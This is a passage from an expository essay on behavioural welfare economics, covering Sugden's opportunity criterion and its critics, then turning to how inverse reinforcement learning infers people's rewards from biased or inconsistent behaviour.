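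This is a good defence of Bernheim and Rangel, but it doesn't give economists like Thaler and Sunstein all they need. They want to know which snack to put at the front of the counter, and they often can't work that out from Thoma's account. Sugden replies that even the underlying desires may vary with context, because whatever people are thinking about seems more important to them at that moment. If so, Thoma's method has no fixed starting point for working out what a person would choose without error. Shifting desires can be accommodated in P* by leaving more options unranked, but the analyst still has to distinguish a change in desires from a misunderstanding of the facts.

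An experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen shows how hard it can be to separate mistakes from preferences. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, than those who chose after lunch. This held whatever time of day the snack would arrive.

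A hungry worker may have overestimated how hungry he would be in a week. Bernheim could treat that as an error of fact and discard the choice. Or the worker may have predicted his hunger correctly but cared more about satisfying it than he did when choosing after lunch, in which case there is no error to correct. Asking him how hungry he expects to be, and then how hungry he is when the snack arrives, would help distinguish the two cases. But if his prediction is right, both choices count, and the apple and the Mars bar remain unranked.

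## Sugden's alternative: judge institutions by opportunity, not by preference satisfaction

Sugden thinks economists should find out whether the worker can get whichever snack he wants when he wants it, and leave the choice between the apple and the Mars bar to him. He thinks they don't need to rank the two snacks.

### Advice for citizens

Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, follows Buchanan in addressing his advice to citizens who are deciding which institutions to accept, rather than to an imagined planner. He calls this approach contractarian because he looks for proposals that each person can value from his or her own point of view. He doesn't try to work out what is best for society as a whole.

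Sugden compares his advice with a financial adviser's. A 30-year-old woman choosing a pension plan doesn't know whether she will later want a world cruise, nursing care or a large bequest to stray dogs. The adviser can still tell her, without judging what matters in her life, that a larger pension is better for her than a smaller one, other things being equal.

This advice also suits people whose preferences are unstable. Sugden describes going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passing a cabinet of cold, sweet drinks. He is thirsty but normally dislikes sweet drinks, and after some hesitation he buys one. If the drinks had been on a lower shelf, he would have left without one. His purchase doesn't reveal a settled preference, but he still values having been able to make it, even on reflection. Economists appeal to the same attitude when they praise markets for *consumer sovereignty*,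 meaning that producers supply whatever customers want and will pay for, whether or not the customers have good reasons.

A critic might ask why it matters that someone can satisfy a whim. Sugden answers that a contractarian only needs to know that people value this opportunity and can do so without contradicting themselves. His answer is enough for readers who share his attitude, but it gives others no reason to adopt that attitude.

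Sugden's approach allows policies that correct people's mistakes, provided that people admit to making them. Most people will agree that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they may welcome a regulator who makes insurers display the most important clauses. Sunstein defends fuel-economy standards for cars by arguing that buyers neglect running costs even when a label states them. Sugden replies that a contractarian can't use this argument unless the buyers themselves think they neglect those costs.

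Sugden turned to opportunity partly because he thinks economists can't reconstruct latent preferences, and philosophers still disagree about whether they can. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) responds to five objections to such theories, including the one about inner rational agents. The pension argument still holds even if Fumagalli is right, because the adviser doesn't need to know, when the woman is 30, what informed preferences she may have at 80.

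### Traders who profit from inconsistent customers

In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) models an economy in which consumers' preferences may be unstable or incoherent. The consumers trade with rational arbitrageurs, who compete with one another to make money by buying at a low price and selling at a higher one.

Suppose one trader buys honey from the villagers at €2 a jar and sells it to them at €4. A rival can buy at €2.50 and sell at €3.50, attract all the customers and still make €1 a jar. Others can then undercut the rival. In equilibrium, no trader can earn more by changing an offer. Everybody can then buy and sell at the same price, and the market clears, meaning people want to buy exactly as many jars as others want to sell.

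Sugden shows that this equilibrium meets his *opportunity criterion*, which roughly requires that people can make any combination of trades that they might all want and that the available goods permit. The arbitrageurs aim only to profit from other people's inconsistency, but their competition for that profit gives their customers these opportunities.

This competition works only if people recognise the better of two prices. Ben may be inconsistent about how much honey he wants to sell, but he has to notice that €2.50 a jar is more than €2. The customers who overpay for electricity because the tariffs confuse them might stay with the worse trader.

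### Feasible, allowable and dominated trades

In his 2018 book, Sugden separates two ideas of opportunity. One is the *individual opportunity criterion*, under which it is in each person's interest to have more options in their opportunity set, however inconsistently they choose.

We can't evaluate a whole economy by applying this criterion to each person in turn. A higher price for honey gives Ben more options and Carla fewer. Ben's opportunity set also includes selling all his jars, which he can do only if other people want to buy them. Sugden therefore adds a criterion of *interactive* opportunity, which concerns what the members of a group can do by trading with one another.

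Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, defines it with three terms. He assumes that everybody always values extra money.

- A combination of trades is *feasible* for a group if it adds up, so that whatever some members give away, other members receive.
- It is *allowable* if each member's part of it is in that member's opportunity set.
- One member's part is *dominated* if that member's opportunity set contains a trade that leaves him or her with more money and the same amount of everything else.

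An economy satisfies the *strong interactive opportunity criterion* if the market clears and, for every group of people, each feasible combination of trades is either allowable or dominated for at least one member. The simpler opportunity criterion requires this only for the group containing everyone. The strong version also covers every smaller group, including each person alone, so nobody has to accept a trade that is worse than keeping what they already own.

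Suppose Ben has ten jars of honey and €10, while Carla has two jars and €40. The market price is €3 a jar. At that price Ben chooses to sell four jars and Carla chooses to buy four, so the market clears. The table shows some other trades they could make with each other.

| Jars Ben gives Carla | Carla pays | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | €12 | Allowable and chosen |
| 6 | €18 | Allowable but not chosen |
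| 6 | €15 | Dominated for Ben, who can get €18 |
| 6 | €24 | Dominated for Carla, who can pay €18 |

Now suppose the village limits everybody to trading three jars. Trading four jars for €12 is still feasible, but it is no longer allowable. It is also not dominated for Ben or Carla, because neither can trade four jars on any terms. The village therefore fails the criterion, even if they both want to trade only three.

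### Why competitive markets pass

To prove that a competitive market always passes, we value each person's part of a trade at market prices. If mᵢ is the change in person i's money and hᵢ the change in i's honey, the value is

vᵢ = mᵢ + 3hᵢ

When Ben gives Carla six jars for €15, his value is 15 − 18 = −3 and hers is −15 + 18 = 3. The values in any feasible combination add up to zero, because whatever one member gives up, another receives. This leaves two cases.

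1. Everybody's value is zero. Each person is trading at market prices, so the whole combination is allowable.
2. Somebody's value is negative. That person could have made the same change in goods at market prices and kept more money, so his or her part is dominated.

Either way, the combination meets the criterion. The same argument works for any number of people and goods. It doesn't depend on why Ben sells four jars, so it holds even though he might have sold six if the buyer had worded the offer differently.

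Sugden's result resembles Bernheim and Rangel's theorem about markets, but it gives markets more specific support. If frames affect choices enough, even a ban on trade leads to a generalised Pareto optimum, but the ban still fails Sugden's criterion. This is because Sugden counts a trade as an opportunity if people might conceivably want it, whether or not anybody does. Someone who sees little value in options that people never use will be less impressed by Sugden's result.

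An economy with only two people can pass without having a single price. Suppose Ben may sell honey at €4 a jar and buy it at €2, while Carla must pay €4 and gets only €2 when she sells. Every trade between them is either allowable or dominated for one of them. But if Carla has a twin with the same goods and the same prices, one twin could sell the other a jar for €3. Both would do better than at the prices they face, but the rules don't allow the sale, so the economy fails. Sugden proves that if an economy passes no matter how many copies of everyone we add, its opportunities must be arbitrarily close to those of a market with a single price for each good.

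### What the theorem leaves out

The criterion takes what people own as given. Suppose Ben owned all twelve jars and all €50. Carla could buy nothing, but the economy would still meet the criterion at any price at which Ben was content to keep everything. Sugden says that the criterion, like Pareto optimality, does not assess distribution. He wrote in 2005 that markets are good at providing this freedom for private goods, and for people who own something others value. So a citizen with little to sell can accept the theorem and still want redistribution before agreeing to rely on markets.

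The theorem also applies only if the market clears. In textbook theory, economists prove that a market-clearing price exists by assuming that preferences are coherent. Sugden instead assumes, among other things, that total demand changes smoothly as prices change, and he defends this only as a plausible generalisation about behaviour. Frames could make demand jump instead. If many shoppers treat €3.00 as much dearer than €2.99, they may want more honey than is for sale at €2.99 and less than is for sale at €3.00, with no price in between to clear the market.

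### Joe buys high and sells low

A person who accepts every trade in a money pump ends up poorer. But nobody has to accept the trades, so offering them enlarges people's opportunity sets, and Sugden's view therefore seems to imply that they should be offered.

Sugden illustrates this problem with a man called Joe. Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket that has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. Before the draw, he can sell the ticket back for £9. There is evidence that people take more risks when unhappy than when happy, and Joe does too. He prefers the ticket to £11 when he is unhappy, but prefers £9 to the ticket when he is happy. Each mood is equally likely at each decision. If Joe is unhappy first and happy later, he buys the ticket, sells it back and loses £2.

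Economists often treat a person like Joe as two selves, each with its own utility function. Sugden gives them these utilities:

| | Doesn't buy | Buys, then sells | Buys and keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy Joe | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Happy Joe | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose Joe starts out unhappy. If he is free to buy and sell, he buys the ticket, then is equally likely to sell it or keep it. This freedom is worth 0.5 on average by unhappy Joe's utilities, but a rule against selling back would be worth 2. The same freedom is worth −1.5 on average by happy Joe's utilities, and a rule against buying would be worth 0. At least one of these rules beats leaving Joe free, whatever weights we use to average the two selves' utilities.

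Sugden thinks Joe can still value his freedom. He treats Joe as one continuing person, who wanted the ticket when he bought it and wanted the £9 when he sold it. Joe can admit that he bought high and sold low without disowning either decision.

Sugden evaluates the options at each stage separately. An extra option makes a menu more valuable if Joe might prefer it to everything else there. At the start he might want the ticket, so the option to buy is valuable. Once he has the ticket he might prefer £9, so the option to sell is valuable too. But a straight offer to take £2 from him would not make his opening menu more valuable, because he would not, in either mood, prefer it to keeping his money.

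By this method, a loss that is worthless as a single offer becomes part of something valuable when Joe reaches it in two steps. That is hard to accept for anyone who cares mainly about where Joe ends up. If he had the same chance every day, he would buy and sell back on about a quarter of days and lose roughly £180 a year. Having that much less to spend on everything else is a loss of opportunity by Sugden's own standard. Sugden could correctly answer that Joe always had the option of keeping the money, but this won't satisfy someone who can predict that Joe won't use that option.

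Sugden's 2004 model suggests a better answer. If traders compete until everybody faces one price, Joe can sell the ticket back for what he paid and loses nothing by changing his mind. Sugden therefore suggests that money pumps in a competitive environment are benign overall. McQuillin and Sugden (2012), in *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences*, extend the analysis to an economy that lasts several periods, in which people can store goods and their preferences may change. They find that competitive markets still efficiently provide people with opportunities to get what they want. Joe is less protected when one seller controls both prices, as the seller of his lottery ticket does.

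### People who want fewer options

Joe doesn't ask anyone to restrain him, but Schubert (2015) objects in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that many people do want to restrain themselves. He finds Sugden's "responsible person", who never wishes to limit future choices, an unconvincing role model. In Sugden's formal theory, being able to bind oneself has no value, so if citizens have to agree on his criterion, someone trying to stop smoking has a reason to reject it.

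Markets are also bad at supplying such restraints. If one firm sells a smoker a cigarette case with a time lock, another firm can profit by selling a tool that opens it. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning: A Reply to Christian Schubert*, Sugden acknowledges this and accepts that some restraints may work only if the law prohibits certain voluntary trades.

Schubert also cites evidence that too many options overwhelm people. In one experiment, shoppers who could taste 24 jams were less likely to buy one than shoppers who could taste six. Sugden replies that later researchers did not replicate the result, and that it is hard to reconcile with the success of Walmart and Amazon. Their success is weaker evidence than it looks, since customers may shop there for low prices or convenience and put up with the large range.

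Schubert would judge institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences. Sugden asks readers to imagine doing their weekly shopping either at a well-stocked supermarket or at a shop that sells only a few exotic products they have never tried. The exotic shop offers more chances to learn new tastes, but most people would care more about getting what they want. The example counts strongly against making learning the main standard, though it doesn't show that learning has no value.

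Sugden has made some concessions on self-control. In 2005, he accepted that a person who enjoys alcohol might support laws that stop people making serious long-term decisions while drunk. In his reply to Schubert, he grants that a contractarian has to take wishes for restraint into account whether or not anyone thinks them worthy, and that the criterion may need amending to cover them. He also says he may have been wrong to present the responsible person so uncritically. In 2021, he called his book's scepticism about how often people admit to self-control problems "perhaps too casual".

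He still maintains that these cases are exceptional, and that most inconsistent choices are more like his purchase of the cold drink, which he did not want anyone to prevent. That may well be true of choices in general, but a few kinds of choice, such as smoking, drinking and gambling, can cause a large share of the harm. A citizen could reasonably accept the opportunity criterion for most goods but reject it for these.

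### Economies that fall short, and reforms with losers

Bernheim objects that Sugden's criterion is all-or-nothing. A village that limits trades to three jars and a village that bans trade both fail it, so an official who can't create a perfectly competitive market can't use it to tell which village is better. Bernheim also suspects that the criterion, like P*, will often fail to distinguish between policies.

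Sugden rejects the comparison with P* because his criterion doesn't require people's choices to agree across frames. He concedes that the criterion is all-or-nothing and sketches an extension, which lists for each group the feasible combinations of trades that are either allowable or dominated for some member. Interactive opportunity increases if these lists grow. The village with the three-jar limit offers more opportunity than the village with the ban, because its lists include trades of up to three jars.

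Sugden applies this to two economies with a barrier between them. Suppose honey costs €3 a jar in Ben and Carla's village and €5 across the river. A bridge opens, and the price settles at €4 on both sides. Ben can now sell a jar to someone across the river for €4, which is better for both of them than their old local prices. They couldn't have made this trade before, so interactive opportunity increases.

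Carla now pays €4 instead of €3. This doesn't shorten any of the lists, because selling his honey at €3 is now a dominated trade for Ben, and dominated trades stay on the list. Sugden acknowledges that interactive opportunity can increase while some people's individual opportunity sets shrink. The extension lets us compare more economies, but it gives Carla no obvious reason to vote for the bridge.

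Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, proposes a test for reforms that enlarge some opportunities and shrink others. A reform is admissible if everybody can still choose what they chose before it and the new economy meets the strong criterion.

Free trade can pass this test with suitable transfers. Carla used to buy four jars for €12. They now cost €16, so she receives €4. Ben used to sell four jars for €12 and now gets €16, so he pays €4. The transfers balance because purchases and sales in the village balanced before. Both can repeat their old trade exactly, and both have new options. (We have to count the transfers as part of what people own. Otherwise the €4 charge would itself violate the strong criterion, since Ben could no longer keep his ten jars and his €10.)

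Carla has still lost something, because eight jars used to cost her €24 and now cost her €28 even after the transfer. Crettez answers that people should take responsibility for the options they did not choose before the reform. This fits badly with Sugden's reason for valuing opportunity, which was to avoid treating the choice people make under any one frame as authoritative. If Carla bought four jars because of the way the shop displayed them, and would have bought eight with another display, the transfer protects the choice that one display happened to produce.

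### Agency and the shaping of preferences

Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, who commented on Sugden's book, think people need more than a wide range of options. People also want a sense of agency, the feeling of being competent and in control of what they do. *Taking psychology seriously* makes a similar case from research on motivation. It calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction, but says it leaves out the capabilities people need to feel in control.

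Sugden agrees that a sense of competence contributes to most people's well-being, but he compares it with health. A person can pursue either by choosing well among the options, for example by taking an interesting job over a better-paid one. Economists therefore don't need a separate criterion for agency any more than they need one for health. A person's resolution to go running every morning involves nobody else, so citizens have nothing to agree on.

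This reply works best for people who already know how to use their options. Some participants in the compound-interest experiment had a valuable investment in their opportunity sets but couldn't work out what 3% a day would earn. They could have taken a course if they had realised they needed one. Under Sugden's criterion, they had the same opportunities as people who understood the offer.

One of Dold and Rizzo's examples is a hypermarket that opens near a small German town. Sugden adds that the hypermarket might change its customers' tastes, and that the new tastes might spread to neighbours who never shop there and leave them feeling less in control of their lives. He concedes that his book does not consider this possibility. The town could still meet the strong criterion, because the criterion depends only on which trades people can make, and the neighbours can make the same trades as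 before.

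## Inferring a goal from an imperfect agent: an impossibility theorem and models of bias

Sugden's criterion lets an economist judge a market without working out what anybody wants. People who design machines to act on someone's behalf do have to work that out, because a navigation program has to recommend a route and a household robot has to deal with dirty plates. Researchers often program the machine to infer people's goals from their observed behaviour. Economists infer preferences from choices in a similar way, and inconsistent behaviour causes much the same trouble for both.

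### From behaviour to a reward function

In *reinforcement learning*, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its designers must first supply a reward function, which expresses the machine's goal in numbers. This is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but much harder for scrambling an egg. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it.

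The observer needs to know which situations the person can be in, which actions are available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. The person's behaviour is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the rewards the person can expect afterwards. A perfectly rational person always takes the action with the highest value. Real people don't, so researchers usually assume that people make random errors, and make them less often when they cost more:

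probability of action a ∝ exp(αQ(a))

If α is 0, the person chooses at random. As α grows, the person comes closer to perfect rationality.

If Ann's errors follow this formula, their frequency shows how strong her preferences are. If she picks the park over the library nine times in ten, the two values differ by (ln 9)/α, or about 2.2/α. If she picks it 99 times in 100, they differ by about 4.6/α. But doubling all her values and halving α would leave every probability the same, so her scale has no natural unit, as Carla's had none in the village.

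Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists who study sequences of decisions arrived at the same formula independently. These economists assume that the person makes no errors but responds to something the observer can't see. If Ann goes to the library one day in ten, a machine learning researcher may call it a slip, while an economist may suppose that she had a book to return. Both accounts fit her choices equally well, but she would have been better off in the park that day only if the visit was a slip.

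The method can work well when people know what they are doing. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers care about in a route, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### Different rewards behind the same rational behaviour

Even perfectly rational behaviour fits many reward functions. Suppose Ann gets a reward of 2 in the park and 1 in the library, and doesn't mind the walk to either. The table compares her rewards with another set that would produce the same behaviour.

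| | Ann's rewards | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the path to the park | 0 | 5 |
| Being in the park | 2 | −3 |
| Taking the road to the library | 0 | 0 |
| Being in the library | 1 | 1 |

In both columns, a trip to the park is worth 2 in total and a trip to the library is worth 1. If a flood cut the path before it reached the park, Ann would go to the library. But a machine that had learned the alternative would still send her down the path, because it counts the path itself as worth 5.

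We can build other reward functions that fit the same behaviour by adding any number to the reward for entering a situation and subtracting it when the person leaves, with an adjustment if the person discounts the future. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that behaviour determines the reward function only up to changes of this kind.

Economists usually get around this by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction readers. The researchers set the reward for giving up on a story at zero, which let them work out what each chapter was worth to its readers. If such an assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but it may predict the wrong behaviour when conditions change.

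Another solution is to watch people with the same rewards in different environments. Seeing Ann's choice after the flood, for example, would rule out the alternative in the table. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for whether two environments differ enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. They also show that no number of environments is enough if something, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the person does. Because nobody can affect the weather, how much a person enjoys sunshine need not change any of their choices. A machine that only has to choose actions doesn't need to know how much they enjoy it, but an economist who wanted to know how well off the person was would.

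All these results assume that the observer knows how people turn rewards into behaviour. They don't apply if the observer also has to work out how rational people are.

### Three explanations of a smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate behaviour into a reward function and a *decision procedure*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

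Suppose Ben always smokes after dinner and never at work. Here are three explanations of what he does:

| Decision procedure | Rewards after dinner | Rewards at work |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | Smoking 1, abstaining 0 | Smoking 0, abstaining 1 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | Smoking −1, abstaining 0 | Smoking 0, abstaining −1 |
| Follows a fixed rule, whatever the rewards | Both 0 | Both 0 |

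On the first explanation, Ben is rational and likes his evening cigarette, so a machine built to help him would offer him one after dinner. On the second, he is perfectly anti-rational and hates it, so the machine would hide the packet. On the third, he has no preference, so it wouldn't matter what the machine did. Most people would think of a fourth explanation, that he wants to stop and gives in to temptation, but his behaviour doesn't favour that one either.

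Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a procedure that ignores the rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching Ben for longer doesn't help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

They also consider how badly a machine could do if it acted on the wrong reward function. The *regret* of a way of behaving, π, under a reward function R is the reward it misses compared with the best way of behaving:

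Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

Here V(π, R) is the total reward the machine can expect from π, and V\*(R) is the most it could expect from any behaviour. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved that, if nothing is known about R, every π satisfies

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

where the maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the maximum on the right is over all behaviours π′ as well.

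To see why, take the reward function R for which the gap between the best and the worst behaviour is largest, and call this gap D. The best behaviour under R is the worst under −R, and vice versa. If we measure the machine's behaviour by R, its regret under R is how far it falls below the maximum, and its regret under −R is how far it stays above the minimum. These two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. In Ben's case, if the possible rewards run from −1 to 1, the worst possible regret for a single decision is 2. A machine that tosses a coin to decide whether to hand him a cigarette limits its average regret to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

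The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't mean that a machine will usually do this badly. But without further assumptions, Ben's behaviour doesn't make the worst case any less likely.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't rule out perfect anti-rationality as an explanation of smoking, even though that explanation seems contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

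Any explanation that fits Ben's behaviour lets us compute that behaviour by applying the decision procedure to the rewards. So no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. But each of the three explanations in the table is barely longer than that description. The third, for example, is the behaviour plus the instruction "ignore the rewards". All three are therefore among the simplest explanations.

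A sensible explanation probably needs more information, including how strong each bias is and when it operates. If Ben were one of the students who priced wine by their social security numbers, the explanation would have to state how far the number moved his price and why such numbers seem to affect some goods more than others. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about which choices are rational, and that even one person's judgment can differ between occasions.

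Even if the conjecture were false, we could not use simplicity to determine whether Ben likes smoking. We can reverse every reward in any explanation and change the decision procedure to treat each reward as its opposite. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by at most a few symbols. A strict preference for short programs might still slightly favour one version, but which version is shorter depends on the programming language, so the difference is not evidence of how Ben feels about smoking.

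Critics have proposed other measures, such as counting the program's running time or requiring the rewards and the procedure to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that similar tricks work against these too. For example, we could spread the complexity between the rewards and the procedure by using the first explanation in half of all situations and the third in the other half.

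They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that observation alone can't provide. One candidate is that people are roughly rational, which rules out the anti-rational smoker. Others are that people have a particular bias, or that we already know what they want in some situations. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) adds judgements so ordinary that people rarely state them, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it.

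Evidence about how a person thinks could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a strong hand and stays in the game while her opponent bets confidently. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could see her reasoning, we would know whether she was relying on the cards or on his confidence. But interpreting what we saw in her brain would require further assumptions.

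### Inferring a taste from a detour

If we assume a particular form of bias, we can learn a surprising amount from a few choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a small map of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A woman takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into one of the doughnut shops on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was nearer.

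Evans and colleagues assume *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a café meal is worth c. The doughnut shop on her route is three steps from her starting point, and the café is five. She heads for the café, so c/6 must be greater than 10/4, and c must be above 15. At the doughnut shop's door, two steps from the café, she goes in for a doughnut, so c/3 must be less than 10, and c must be below 30. On these assumptions, she values the café meal at between one and a half and three times as much as the doughnut. An observer who assumed that she was rational apart from random errors would probably conclude that she preferred doughnuts.

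This woman is *naive*, because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. A *sophisticated* person does foresee it, and may take a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. But someone might also take a long route because she was heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. Evans and colleagues' program therefore considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates, levels of random error and degrees of foresight. It calculates how probable each combination is, given the route.

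The researchers compared the program's conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 people were told that the walker knew the area and usually went to the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of both the doughnut and the detour. In another, 71 people saw one of the two routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. This group mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the explanations similarly.

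In the last experiment, the walker bought a doughnut on two trips and took the long detour to the café on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, although she had gone there only once. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed. This suggests that many people don't simply count how often someone chooses each option, but with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, it doesn't show that most people would think she preferred the café.

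Agreement with human judges shows that the program's assumptions about temptation match people's, but not that those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for other ways to test such programs. The program also treats the walker's *undiscounted* utility as her real preference. This is the economists' long-run criterion, which Bernheim and Rangel declined to assume was correct.

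### When knowing the bias isn't enough

Evans and colleagues' program can distinguish a person's preferences from temptation partly because it assigns utility only to places to eat. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask what we can learn without such restrictions. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts the future.

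In one example, a man can join a gym. Joining gives him −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30, while going home gives him 0. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Before he joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so he joins. Once he has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home. Discounting has made him abandon a plan worth 13 in total, and a helpful machine might encourage him to exercise.

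We can find other rewards that produce the same behaviour:

| | Skalse and Abate's rewards | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Later benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −30 |
| Going home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| Total for joining and exercising | 13 | −2 |

In the alternative, he loves signing up but hates being a member. Before joining, he values the plan at 14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1, as before. After joining, exercising is worth −46 + 30/2 = −31 and going home is worth −30, so he still prefers going home by 1. His probabilities of error are therefore unchanged. But without discounting, his best plan is now to stay away from the gym, so a machine that urged him to exercise would make him worse off.

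Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any environment where every sequence of actions must end, each reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in the observed person but a different best plan for someone who discounts consistently. The only exception is when the consistent discount rate matches the observed person's discounting over the first step. The theorem covers both naive and sophisticated people.

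We can avoid the difficulty by assuming that people never enjoy joining a gym for its own sake. The economists' model of time-inconsistent choice makes a similar assumption, since it attaches utility only to what people consume. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but they concern what people want, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

### Learning the bias, and learning from it

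Nobody has a full list of human biases, so one approach is to have the machine learn them from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around a grid. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the simulated people's decision procedure, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour.

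One approach to escaping Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem starts by assuming that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because a person who consistently seeks the lowest reward also plans the same way everywhere. The approach therefore adds one of two further assumptions, either that the person is close to rational or that the machine already knows the rewards in some environments.

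Learning the bias gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracy worsened the results more than learning the bias improved them. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model on tasks where the rewards are known, so that it infers rewards directly from behaviour without modelling the decision procedure. This approach also relies on somebody to supply the correct rewards for those tasks, which is easier for a navigation puzzle than for smoking.

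Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biases can even make a person's goals easier to infer. Suppose a perfectly rational driver would merge into a lane and stay there whether or not she liked speed, because overtaking would gain her nothing in the end. Her driving then doesn't show how much she likes speed. But a short-sighted driver will start to overtake if she likes speed and stay in lane if she doesn't, so her driving does show her preference.

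Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of bias in 20 small random environments. For seven of them, at least one strength of the bias made behaviour more informative about the person's goal than perfect rationality did, provided the observer knew the bias. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. When the observer instead assumed that a systematically biased person made only random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming random errors.

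This study used only simulated people because checking an inference requires knowing the true rewards, and nobody has an independent record of what real people want. This problem goes back to Armstrong and Mindermann.

### People who are still learning

Someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers may look inconsistent, even though her tastes haven't changed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about such a person. They assume that she has a fixed reward function and learns about it from experience, while the observer sees only her choices.

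Suppose first that the observer knows only that she learns well, meaning that her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which option is best by predicting that her latest choice is her favourite. If her total loss after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 + f(T). But no method can reliably recover how much she likes the other options. Once she watches almost nothing but thrillers, the observer can't tell whether she finds comedies unbearable or nearly as good.

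Suppose instead that she keeps making random errors of the usual kind, and that her beliefs about her own rewards become accurate over time. An observer who knows α and has fixed the zero of the scale can then recover the size of her rewards from how often she chooses each option. So a person who keeps making mistakes reveals more than one who stops, which fits what Chan and colleagues found. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend both results to people who move between situations, as long as the observer gives less weight to situations the person has rarely visited.

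Buchanan would have questioned the assumption of a fixed reward function. If the woman acquired her taste for thrillers by watching them, she had no such taste to discover at the start, and a different first month might have given her a taste for comedies instead.

Other recent work lets people's attention vary instead of their knowledge. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot collects some demonstrations of a task, then asks for more to clarify what the first ones left unclear. People attend to different features in the two sets, so the researchers estimate a separate pattern of attention for each but assume that the same rewards lie behind both. An economist would call the two sets of demonstrations two frames. Assuming shared rewards amounts to assuming the latent preference that Infante and colleagues criticized. The assumption may well hold for someone who forgot to show the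 robot that a cup must stay upright, but it is much less plausible for Joe, whose desire for cake depends on where the cake is.

Beliefs raise the same problem as rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) points out that behaviour also leaves open what an agent believes about how the world works, and these beliefs affect what it will do in new conditions. Whether the woman who walked past the closed noodle shop does so again tomorrow depends on what she believed the first time.

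### Bias models and the economist's judgement about mistakes

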